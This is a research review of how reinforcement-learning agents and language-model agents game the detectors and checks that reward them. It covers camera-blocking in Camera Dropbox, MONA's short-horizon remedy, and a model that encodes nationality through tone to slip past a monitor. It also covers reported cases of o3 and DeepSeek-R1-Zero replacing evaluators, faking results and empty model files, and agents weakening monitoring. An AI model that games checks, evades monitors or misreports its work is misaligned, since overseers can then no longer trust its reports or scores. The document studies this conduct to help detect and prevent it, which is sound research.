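None of these agents games its detector, because their rewards in training come from the true labels. The robot that digs ten times is rewarded only if it brings real gold to the depot. Digging has no direct penalty, so the extra digs waste only a little time at a cell with real gold, but at a pyrite cell they lead the robot to go to the depot without gold.

The behaviour still resembles two of the three kinds of gaming. Reversing through the junction resembles avoidance, since the agent commits the violation where its detector cannot register it. Waiting in the foyer resembles spoofing, because it makes the detector's output add up to an event that did not happen. But these agents lose reward by acting on a false machine state, so better learning would tend to remove the behaviour. If the reward were based on that false state, the agent would gain from the behaviour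 and better learning would entrench it.

Under best-guess tracking, the log of a car that has reversed through a red light contains no violation whether or not the car benefits from the omission, so the log cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

The protection depends on being able to compute true rewards during training, an assumption that Li and colleagues would like to relax. Outside simulation, true rewards are often unavailable for the same reason as true labels.

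### What the same behaviour would earn if belief were paid

Suppose the trainer rewards the Gold Mining robot according to its belief, as Prob-IRM does. When the robot reaches the depot, its reward is then the probability it assigns to having gold, instead of 1 for having real gold. The discount factor is 0.99 and each move reduces the reward by 0.02, as in the original task. The distances are invented. The robot starts on the pyrite cell rated 0.3, the depot is two moves away, and a cell with real gold is two moves away in the other direction. The detector gives the real gold a probability of 1.

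| Plan, with IBU tracking | Belief at the depot | Machine return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig once at the pyrite cell | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Dig twice at the pyrite cell | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Dig ten times at the pyrite cell | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.04 |
| Walk to the real gold and dig once | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Before rounding, ten digs at the pyrite earn 0.834 and the trip to the real gold earns 0.825, so the robot would stay and dig. This meets the definition of gaming because the machine return rises slightly while the true return falls from 0.825 to below zero. The robot's apparent return exceeds its true one by 0.87. Ten digs is the best number because further digs lose more to discounting than they gain from added belief. If the detector assigned the real gold a probability of only 80%, the best plan at that cell would be to dig three times, for a machine return of 0.80,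 and digging at the pyrite would lead by a wider margin.

Best-guess tracking would be easier to exploit. At the pyrite cell rated 0.6, a single dig moves the machine to "has gold" with full confidence. The agent then makes the same two moves to the depot and earns a machine return of 0.94.

Waiting outside the kitchen would also be rewarded. If the agent waits twelve steps in the foyer and then leaves, its reward under IBU's belief is about 0.87 after discounting at 0.99, while its true return is about 0.03. An agent that cleans the house earns at most 0.85 on average, because the door and the chores reduce its return. In Traffic Light, a trainer that based rewards on the best guess would never penalize the agent for crossing a red light in reverse.

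These examples depend on errors in the belief. An agent cannot game a belief that is always correct given the agent's full history. Let Yₜ be the total reward that the machine has truly given by step t, and suppose the trainer gives the agent E[Yₜ | hₜ] − E[Yₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁], the change in the best estimate of that total. Averaged over all the histories that a policy produces, this reward equals E[Yₜ] − E[Yₜ₋₁], the average true reward at step t. Every policy's average machine return therefore equals its average true return, provided that episodes end at the same step either way.

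This works only if the history includes the agent's own actions. The correct belief then takes into account that the robot has already dug in the same cell, and it does not depend on the robot's policy. If the belief is based only on the detector's labels, the policy can make it less accurate by changing how often a given label is right.

TDM could in principle provide such a belief, but consistency guarantees only that a perfect predictor exists. A trained predictor will overestimate progress on some histories, and Li and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly when some transitions are too rare in the training data. If the trainer based the reward on the predictor's output, the agent would have an incentive to seek out the histories it overestimates.

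### Later systems that train without true rewards

Two later projects train agents without the true rewards, so the agents could in principle game the detector. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on recorded trajectories with true labels, then replaces the labelling function completely with that classifier. The agent treats the classifier's output as correct when tracking the machine state and computing its reward. The researchers then score the finished policy on true labels, the comparison needed to test for gaming.

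Most agents did well by that measure. In GeoGrid, a grid of coloured circles and triangles that the agent sees as an image, they scored 1.00 out of 1 on visiting three objects in order and 0.94 on visiting all six under rules about their order. In DrawerWorld, a simulated robot arm learned to hold up a red box and earned a true return of 1,538, more than twice the 736 of the best recorded trajectory. It scored 0.61 out of 1 on a task that involved finding and lifting a green box. The true scores alone are not enough to tell whether that shortfall comes from label errors or from incomplete learning.

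One comparison method had no reward machine and used a neural network to predict the reward for each whole task. In DrawerWorld, its policy earned a high return according to this network but almost none according to the true labels, so the agent had learned to exploit the network's errors at the expense of the task. The network had little to learn from because the recordings contained few successes, or none for some tasks, whereas the event classifier had examples of the individual events. Li and colleagues warn that reward hacking can still occur when the agent interprets an event differently from the human.

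The other project, *RM-VLM*, bases reward on the belief about the machine state. Parac, Ardon and colleagues point out that the 2024 work does not specify what reward to give when that state is uncertain. They also refine IBU by using each event's measured error rates and a prior over labels that depends on the machine state. For example, every object in GeoGrid has a colour and a shape, so the label "red" without any shape is probably an error. For the robot tasks, they also add machine states for physical preconditions, such as a drawer that must be unlocked before it can open.

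They trained policies on recorded data with best-guess tracking, IBU and their fuller update. All three did about equally well where the labels were reliable. On a robot task that involved opening a drawer and a window, the vision-language model was wrong about the window in 41% of the recorded images. The fuller update succeeded in 98% of episodes, against 59% for the best guess and 49% for IBU. Imitating the recordings with no reward reached 60%, so the rewards did not help the two simpler methods. Part of the difference may come from the reward machines, since only the fuller update used the added states.

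Parac, Ardon and colleagues also flipped GeoGrid labels at random, in training and in testing, and measured true success.

| Labels flipped | Visit all six in order: best guess / IBU / fuller update | Avoid triangles: best guess / IBU / fuller update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.84 / 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.80 / 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 / 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 / 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.59 / 0.79 |

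IBU's collapse on the first task is not evidence of gaming. Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute it to a belief spread too thinly over the machine's states. The flips were random, so the agent could not seek them out, and it learned from recordings instead of exploring. Detecting gaming would also require knowing how much belief-based reward the failed policies earned, but the published results include only true success.

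In a separate test, agents explored GeoGrid freely while a classifier's labels determined their reward. They matched agents whose classifier had learned from true labels. The classifier was right on almost every image, however, so the agents had few errors to exploit.

The fuller update does not remove the repeated-look error either, because it still treats the detector's errors on successive steps as independent. In a worked example by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the task is to reach a red object, and the detector wrongly reports "red" with no shape. The update puts only 6% of the belief on success, whereas a best guess would have put all of it there. But if the agent stays in a cell where the detector makes this mistake every time, and the label prior is the same in both machine states, the published formula gives a belief in success of 47% after ten steps and more than 50% on the eleventh.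 If the trainer bases reward on that belief, the agent is rewarded for staying in the cell.

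## Experiments in which agents fool the sensors that pay them

The decisive test of detector gaming would be to train an agent on a reward machine whose events come from a detector the agent can influence, then compare the machine return with the true return. A brief search found no published study that does this. Li and colleagues came close with GeoGrid and DrawerWorld, but they did not set out to make the detector easy to fool.

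*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to tampering, although an outsider, rather than the learner, changes the labels. The thesis targets the labelling function partly because engineers may build it as a separate program. That program may run on a server that receives each step (s, a, s') from the agent and returns the detected events. The agent could then send the server false reports of its own steps, without having to break into anything.

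The remaining evidence comes from experiments without an explicit reward machine. *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reward tampering from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function. Experiments have produced both. Some agents block a camera, while others leave the equipment alone and learn behavior that a trained detector wrongly classifies as success.

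### A box in front of the camera

In *A Toy Model of the Control Problem*, Armstrong (2015) imagined a robot that pushes blocks into a hole. Its designers want only one block there. A camera looks along the bottom row of the grid, and a control program switches the robot off as soon as the camera detects a block in the hole. One block gives the robot a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and a second block raises the probability to 0.9999. To deliver more than one block, the robot first has to push a block into the camera's line of sight. This can increase its expected reward by at most 0.01, so the plan is worthwhile only if the extra moves reduce its expected reward by less than that.

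Armstrong later programmed the puzzle. In *Toy Model of the AI Control Problem*, the robot plans to a set depth, and at a depth of 20 it blocks the camera and pushes every box into the hole.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) greatly increased the reward for deception. In its version, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid has two boxes and at most 50 steps. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. No box starts on the edge of the grid, so the camera has a clear view at first. But the agent can block that view by pushing one box into the bottom row, drop the other into the hole from above, and then push the first box along the row into the hole.

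The designers' intention fits a machine with two states:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no box delivered | a box enters the hole | 1 | u₁ |
| u₁, one box delivered | a box enters the hole | −1 | u₁ |

When this machine runs on true labels, it gives the "ideal" reward, which Farquhar and colleagues use to judge the agent but never show it. In training, the machine leaves u₀ only when the camera detects a delivery, and reaching u₁ ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering a box whether or not the camera detects it. If the camera's view is blocked, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent gets another 1 for delivering the second box.

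This is avoidance, since a real event goes undetected. Suppose the honest plan takes 6 steps and the blocking plan takes 16. Blocking raises the machine return from 0.94 to 1.84 and lowers the true return from 0.94 to −0.16, so it meets the definition of gaming. The exact number of steps hardly matters, because even a blocking plan that uses all 50 steps has a machine return of 1.5, more than any honest plan can get.

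While the box stays in place, it hides deliveries and keeps the machine in u₀ without further effort from the agent. But u₀ gives no reward by itself, unlike the warehouse robot's approved state. The agent has to push another box into the hole for each extra reward, so with two boxes it can gain only one reward it should not have.

Averaged over ten trials, training with ordinary PPO converged to blocking the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the published data without repeating the full training. The PPO agents blocked the camera and delivered both boxes in 91.5% of episodes, and behaved as intended in 7.7%.

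A reader of Armstrong's post suggested also ending the episode whenever something blocks the camera's view. That would stop this plan, but also an honest agent that pushes its box along the bottom row, because the box is between the camera and the hole until it falls in.

### What a short horizon prevents

Farquhar and colleagues designed Camera Dropbox to test a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). A MONA agent ignores later rewards and chooses the action that maximises r(s, a) + r^A(s, a), where r is the reward for the current step and r^A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful they expect the action to be later.

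In Camera Dropbox, approval is the value of the next state under a policy that performs the task as intended. Pushing a box in front of the camera brings no immediate reward and delays the intended delivery, so it gets less approval than a step towards the hole. The agent does not count the reward for the second box because it comes several steps later.

The MONA agents, trained with PPO, never blocked the camera in the final results and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. To test whether they had just failed to discover the trick, Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. That policy stopped blocking it in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task, so MONA removes the incentive to block the camera even for an agent that already knows how.

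Another experiment varied how far ahead the agent optimises, using exact planning instead of PPO. Longer horizons made blocking more common. With random noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at least one horizon still gave good performance without blocking. In a version with translucent boxes, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the view, and the safe range of horizons grew with the number needed. A designer would not normally know how many steps the shortest deception takes.

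MONA is designed to prevent deceptions that need at least two steps. It gives no protection when a single action produces a false reward. This matters for a reward machine because the machine can turn a false label into immediate approval.

In the coffee task at γ = 0.9, an overseer could set the approval for each move to the value of the pair (s, u) that follows. From (4, 6) without coffee, stepping left to the coffee machine leads to a pair worth 0.81, while stepping down to (4, 5) leads to one worth 0.656, because the agent would have to go back. If the detector falsely reports coffee at (4, 5) and the overseer relies on the detected machine state, the step down gets an approval of 1, so a fully short-sighted agent skips the coffee. The overseer therefore needs information about the machine state from a source other than the detector the agent can fool.

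In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy computed with the ideal reward, which a designer with only a fallible detector would not have. Heath replaced that policy with simple classifiers that predict from the time step, state and action whether behaviour will be intended or deceptive. The best run showed no camera blocking, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the runs used a single random seed. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely push a box into the hole has had little chance to learn to cheat.

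### A monitor that reads the agent's text

Another task in the same study uses one copy of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and another as the detector. The agent summarises a loan application without saying where the applicant comes from, then accepts or rejects the loan using only that summary. The detector reads the summary and penalises any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Since a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

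Ordinary training produced agents that beat this limit while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with almost no money left after expenses, the summary described a very low debt ratio. When the experimenters changed only the nationality to English, the summary warned of "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality labels also sharply reduced the agents' scores, which is good evidence that the decisions depended on those labels.

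The monitor, serving as the event detector, missed a violation in the first step, which led to the agent getting a reward in the second. The penalty may not have taught the agent to hide anything, though. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

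MONA agents did not use nationality when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the summary alone. When the researchers instead based it on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from the summary, the agents cheated again by learning to influence that decision through tone. In the study's remaining task, a model wrote the tests for its own code, and ordinary training led it to write one trivial test ten times.

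### What vision-language rewards mistake for progress

An agent may be able to fool a trained detector without hiding or altering anything. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied rewards from models that convert an agent's recent behaviour and a written instruction into vectors and measure how closely the vectors' directions match. Each task is a list of instructions, and a pointer marks the one the agent is working on, much as a reward machine's state does.

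The extra rewards made learning worse. On a long navigation task in MiniGrid, agents scored 24.9 without them, and 12.4 and 19.4 with the two kinds of vision-language reward. Agents that instead received a bonus for seeing new things scored 55.5. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key, the model gave rewards even for falling off cliffs. Agents favoured the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in one direction, over the well-timed ones the task needs.

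The models' scores also stayed high when Huang and colleagues reversed the behaviour, negated the instruction, cut off part of either one, or swapped the order of two sub-tasks. A reward machine tracks order itself, so its detector only has to recognise one event at a time. But if the task is to turn the power off before doing maintenance, one false report of "power off" makes the machine accept the wrong order.

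Huang and colleagues compared missed and false rewards by altering a detector that recognised every sub-goal correctly. In one version, they removed some percentage of the rewarded states. In the other, they kept all the rewarded states but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards harmed learning more. This agrees with Nodari's finding that false events damaged trained agents more than hidden events did.

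The comparison is uneven, however, because on a map with 100 locations and five sub-goals, an error rate of 20% removes one true reward but adds 20 false ones. The conclusion is plausible for labels that mark progress, since the agent has nothing to exploit when the detector misses a coffee. But when a label marks a violation, a miss is the error that benefits the agent, as with the warehouse robot's covered camera.

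BiMI, a proposed remedy, rewards an instruction only once, and only when its score exceeds a threshold set using correct examples. It then subtracts the fraction of steps on which the detector fired during the previous round of training. If the detector fired on 30% of those steps, the reward for a new detection is 0.7. Scores on MiniGrid rose from 12.4 to 37.5 with one reward model and from 19.4 to 33.6 with the other, but both models' scores fell in a third environment, Crafter. The threshold's statistical guarantee covers how often the detector recognises correct behaviour. It does not limit the rate of false detections once an agent starts to look for them.

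*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trains an agent on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training while the true success rate stayed at zero. The agent collected rewards for assemblies that the model wrongly detected as finished, so the entire increase in predicted reward was overestimation.

### When success and false success rise together

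Training against a faulty detector can also make an agent better at both the task and fooling the detector. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer was already partly open, and pulling it further counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle one stayed shut. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt. The experimenters measured the true outcome from the simulator.

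Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and pulled the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points, most of them uncertain by three to five points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with automatic stopping | +5.7 | +11.1 |
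| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures in all five runs. Training on true task completion used the same robot, task and method, so the comparison is strong evidence that the detector caused the increase. Luo and colleagues then ran some of the trained policies on a physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2% of 120 trials after Robometer training and in 10.0% after training on true completion.

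This is spoofing in the sense that the detected outcome includes an event that did not occur, though nothing suggests a plan to deceive. Whether it meets the definition of gaming depends on the baseline and on how bad it is to pull the wrong drawer. If only success counts, the true return rose compared with the starting policy. But Robometer training also increased the share of all attempts, including successful attempts, that pulled the upper drawer by 15.7 points. If each such attempt lowers the true return by c, the net change is 0.102 − 0.157c, which is negative once c exceeds 0.65, and an engineer who tracks only the success rate would miss the decline.

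The version with automatic stopping closely resembles a reward machine with one working state and one terminal state. At each step, the robot receives a small penalty and a reward based on estimated progress. The episode ends when Robometer's estimate of success exceeds 0.6. On recorded attempts from a related experiment, this test detected success in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of true successes. Later images cannot correct a false detection because the episode has already ended.

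In a reward machine with more stages, the same false label would move the robot on to the next stage, such as putting a cup in the drawer. If the next detector checks only for a cup in a drawer, the first error would help the robot earn the reward for that stage too.

### Why the wrong drawer became more common

The robot opened the wrong drawer more often even though Robometer did not score it above success. Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that penalises large departures from the starting policy:

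new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(score/β).

The constant β sets how strongly the penalty discourages the policy from changing. The example below uses invented scores, starting shares close to the real ones, and a β of 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.60 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.55 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 46% |

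Early in training, most attempts accomplish nothing and score badly. Opening the wrong drawer scores far better, so training turns some of these attempts into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace, even if it isn't the best one available.

Luo and colleagues tested this rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and not a decoy. They predicted in advance that Robometer training would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

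The same imbalance explains why Robometer had looked accurate. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success higher than a random failure, was 0.850 for the untrained robot. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it was only 0.539, little better than chance. These made up about 17% of all failures, so the remaining, easier failures must have had an AUROC of about 0.91 and dominated the average.

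For a reward machine, an engineer would need separate error rates for each event and each kind of near miss, weighted by the reward the machine gives for the mistake. The images must also show the difference between the event and the near miss. Luo and colleagues limited the rise in wrong-drawer failures by scoring each attempt on altered images, in which every object not named in the instruction was returned to its starting position. Robometer then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. This method works only when software can redraw the scene and the error involves moving the wrong object.

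### Error rates that change without gaming

A detector can get worse at catching the failures that remain after training, even when the agent has no incentive to fool it. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports a tray task in which a fixed visual judge sometimes accepts a "hover", one kind of failed attempt, as a success. Training kept only attempts that had truly succeeded, so the robot was not rewarded for accepted hovers. The trained robot produced fewer accepted hovers, but the judge accepted a larger share of the remaining hovers.

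Suppose hovers fall from 40 to 10 per hundred attempts while the judge's acceptance rate rises from 30% to 60%. Accepted hovers then fall from 12 to 6. Someone who looked only at the acceptance rate could conclude that the robot was learning to deceive. The falling total, viewed alone, could hide the fact that the judge had become less reliable. Evidence of gaming requires both figures and a comparison with an agent trained on true rewards.

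One simple precaution is to raise the detector's confidence threshold. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to select robot attempts for training, and found its yes-or-no answers too optimistic. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on a small, fixed sample of 40 attempts that people had labelled. A higher threshold would not have helped much with the drawers, because Robometer scored many wrong-drawer attempts as highly as real successes.

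### Detectors written by a language model

Creus Castanver and colleagues, whose detectors are code written by a language model, also compared models of different sizes. They generated reward machines and labelling code for 1,000 grid tasks and had another language model judge whether they were correct. Larger models wrote valid task structures much more reliably. But a judge that reads the code may miss the same special case as the model that wrote it, and a correctness score does not measure how much an agent could gain from a remaining bug.

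Their agents learned hard tasks with such machines. In a Minecraft-like world, the environment rewards only mining a diamond, and the reward machine adds rewards for gathering wood, stone and iron on the way. An ordinary PPO agent made almost no progress, while the agent with the generated machine regularly completed the whole sequence. This is good evidence that the labels were accurate enough for this task, because the agent cannot get the diamond by triggering false labels.

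The environment's own reward also limits the damage from a bug. Suppose the labelling function reports "iron collected" when the agent strikes any grey block. The false label earns the agent one extra reward, and the machine then directs it to the diamond without the iron it needs. If the diamond is worth more than the time saved, a good learner will still collect real iron. Without a separate reward for the diamond, the machine's final reward would depend only on the labelling functions, and a similar bug in the last one would let the agent earn that reward by striking the wrong block.

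## Reported cases of language-model agents misleading task checks

The systems described here are language-model agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and use other software to finish a task. None of them used a reward machine, but a program or a second model checks their work and reports events such as "tests pass" or "step complete", as a detector does. How relevant each case is to reward machines depends on whether the agent avoided, faked or altered a check, and on whether the false result changed the agent's reward or what it could do next.

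### Cheating when the score earns nothing

The most detailed early account is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It describes OpenAI's model o3 working on programming and research tasks. In one case, o3 returned a correct answer that the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing. In others, it altered the comparison between its answer and the right one, or replaced the evaluator with a program that always reported success. Copying the answer is spoofing, because the check passes although the agent did not solve the problem. Altering the comparison and replacing the evaluator are corruption.

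In tests by METR, o3 often planned to cheat without being asked to, and asking it not to made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the results as 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat and 95% with a request to use only the methods the designer intended. With a request not to "reward hack", the figure was 70%, only two runs fewer than with the original prompt. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. This is good evidence that the behaviour occurs unprompted and that misunderstanding the task does not explain all of it.

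Reported cases are weak evidence of how often agents cheat. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the RE-Bench agents cheated more because they could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different. METR also expects its counts to be too low. When it compared two ways of detecting cheating in older runs, both found the same two cases, but one missed two further cases and the other missed one.

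METR notes that o3 received no reward for its evaluation scores. It infers that the model learned to cheat in training environments that resembled these tests. METR also excludes the successful cheating it detects from its published capability results, so a false pass usually did not improve those results.

A false pass can still mislead the people who read the score. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the time-horizon estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

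| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Someone whose checks missed all the cheating would see only the last figure, which is at least 24 times the first. In one of METR's examples, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would later decide its score. The agent learned about a later check from an earlier one that had reported no false event.

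Cheating also occurs outside evaluations. Rogero cites a study in which the company Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Transluce judged nearly 2% of one set of transcripts to contain severe cases.

### Faked steps in a chain of tasks

In a reward machine, a false event can help the agent on a later step. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to testing this with language models. It gave 13 models, from 2024 and 2025, chains of up to seven tasks in which each task requires files from earlier ones. In one chain, the agent finds a suspicious period in a computer's logs, extracts the records from that period, and matches them to other data.

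One of Thaman's cases clearly shows an agent spoofing an intermediate event. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to prepare data, train a small model and measure its accuracy. The submission check tested only whether the report contained three accuracy figures and whether a model file existed. The agent read the check, invented plausible figures and saved an empty model file. The submission passed although the agent had trained nothing.

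A hidden grader then recomputed the results and recorded the run as an exploit. In the chained tasks, the grader also recomputes earlier outputs and rejects forged ones, so a faked step does not unlock the next. Faked or skipped steps were still the most common kind of exploit, at 31% of cases. Another 24% involved reading answers from nearby files that were not part of the task.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, cheated in 0.6% of cases. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the result as a strong association and not as proof that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

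Every model cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took a median of 23 tool calls to solve honestly instead of 12. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the warehouse robot example, in which gaming is worthwhile when it takes less effort than the honest alternative.

To check the automatic classifier, Thaman inspected 50 runs it had not flagged and found no missed exploits. This result is reassuring but still compatible with a miss rate of almost 6% among unflagged runs, which is large compared with most of the rates in the study.

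The exploit rate was low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five, where it averaged 8.1%. Some increase would occur even if a memory that carries false progress forward had no effect, because a longer chain offers more chances to cheat. If an agent cheated independently on 1.7% of steps, it would cheat in about 8% of five-step chains and 11% of seven-step chains. The observed rate instead levelled off after five.

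Thaman attributes the jump to the tasks, because the fifth step is the first one the agent cannot check for itself, as the grader uses hidden data. Each model also ran only five chains of each length, so the 8.1% at length five is about five of 65 chains across the 13 models, too few to establish the shape of the curve. The study shows that agents fake intermediate steps, but for these reasons it does not isolate what memory adds.

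*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked, and a false pass could influence what happened next. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, while a hidden test might use both in one query.

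Code from every model passed nearly all the visible tests but failed many hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although program size explained only a fifth of the variation. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

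That compiler is plainly spoofing, but much of the gap may be ordinary failure. An agent can build each feature honestly and still get the interactions between features wrong. Weaker models had larger gaps, but this would also be expected if they were just worse programmers. Zhao and colleagues argue that any gap reflects gaming because the specification required the combined behaviour, but this does not distinguish a program that games the tests from one with bugs the tests miss.

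Two of the study's three search methods use the visible score to choose which version of the program to keep or develop further. A false pass can make them continue from a bad version, much as a false label moves a reward machine to the wrong state. The third method keeps revising the latest version. With one agent, Claude Code, all three methods produced gaps of 43 to 48 points, and the worst method differed between the other two agents. The results don't consistently show that carrying a false pass forward made the gap larger.

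### Rubrics and milestones that pay the agent

In training, a false pass earns reward. Baker and colleagues recorded the reasoning of OpenAI models in training, and Rogero quotes an example in which a model plans to make a verification function always report success. The best source for a measured rate is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria such as whether the answer mentions a particular risk. A second model, the verifier, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry.

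The verifier acts as a labelling function with many events. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its decisions with those of three stronger models, whose decisions did not affect training. At regular checkpoints, they calculated the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Medical: share rejected | Science: share rejected |
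|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

As with the accepted hovers in the tray task, a rising share does not necessarily mean more false credits, because there may be fewer genuine ones left to gain. The rewards are better evidence. Under the weaker verifier, the training reward kept rising while the reward given by the three stronger models levelled off and then began to decline. If the three stronger models' scores stand in for the truth, the final model had a higher detected return but a lower true return than the model midway through training, which meets the definition of gaming. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker verifier had also lost a quarter of its earlier improvement by the end of training.

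Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they cannot say how much the result varies between training runs. The three judges may also make some of the same mistakes as the verifier.

The most common error, about a third of cases, was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. Other errors included giving credit when the answer only implied the required claim, or when it addressed the right topic but missed the required point. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. If a reward machine needs "coffee and mail" in one label, its event detector could make the same mistake.

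Correct labels did not guarantee better answers. After medical training with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The rubrics mostly rewarded including content and rarely penalised errors or padding. The problem was a badly specified reward rather than a fooled detector, as with a reward machine that rewards getting coffee without requiring its delivery.

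In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the judge that grades the answers. This reliably reproduces reward hacking, and they can identify when it begins because they know which errors the model can exploit. However, neither rubric study involves a record of progress. The verifier grades one finished answer, so a false credit does not affect any later stage.

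Milestone rewards are closer to reward machines in form. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses an indicator that takes the state, the action and the next state, and returns 1 if the step completed a sub-goal, which makes it a labelling function for a single event. In a simulated household it detects changes such as an object becoming hot, and in a simulated shop it detects moves to a page nearer the right product. The indicator uses the simulator's own feedback, so it leaves the agent fewer errors to exploit than a camera or a language model would. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) applies milestones to agents that operate phone apps. A language model writes the milestones, and the trainer marks each step that matches one. A brief search found no published rate of falsely earned milestones for either kind of agent.

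How the trainer combines step rewards also matters. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identifies summing them as a main cause of hacking when a model scores each step. Suppose two useful steps score 0.6 each and an agent adds five empty steps that score 0.5 each. The sum rises from 1.2 to 3.7, while the lowest score falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The same research found much less hacking when a step's value was the minimum of the rewards still to come. A reward machine that gives a reward for each transition also sums its rewards, so it can have this weakness wherever a loop lets the agent repeat a falsely detected event.

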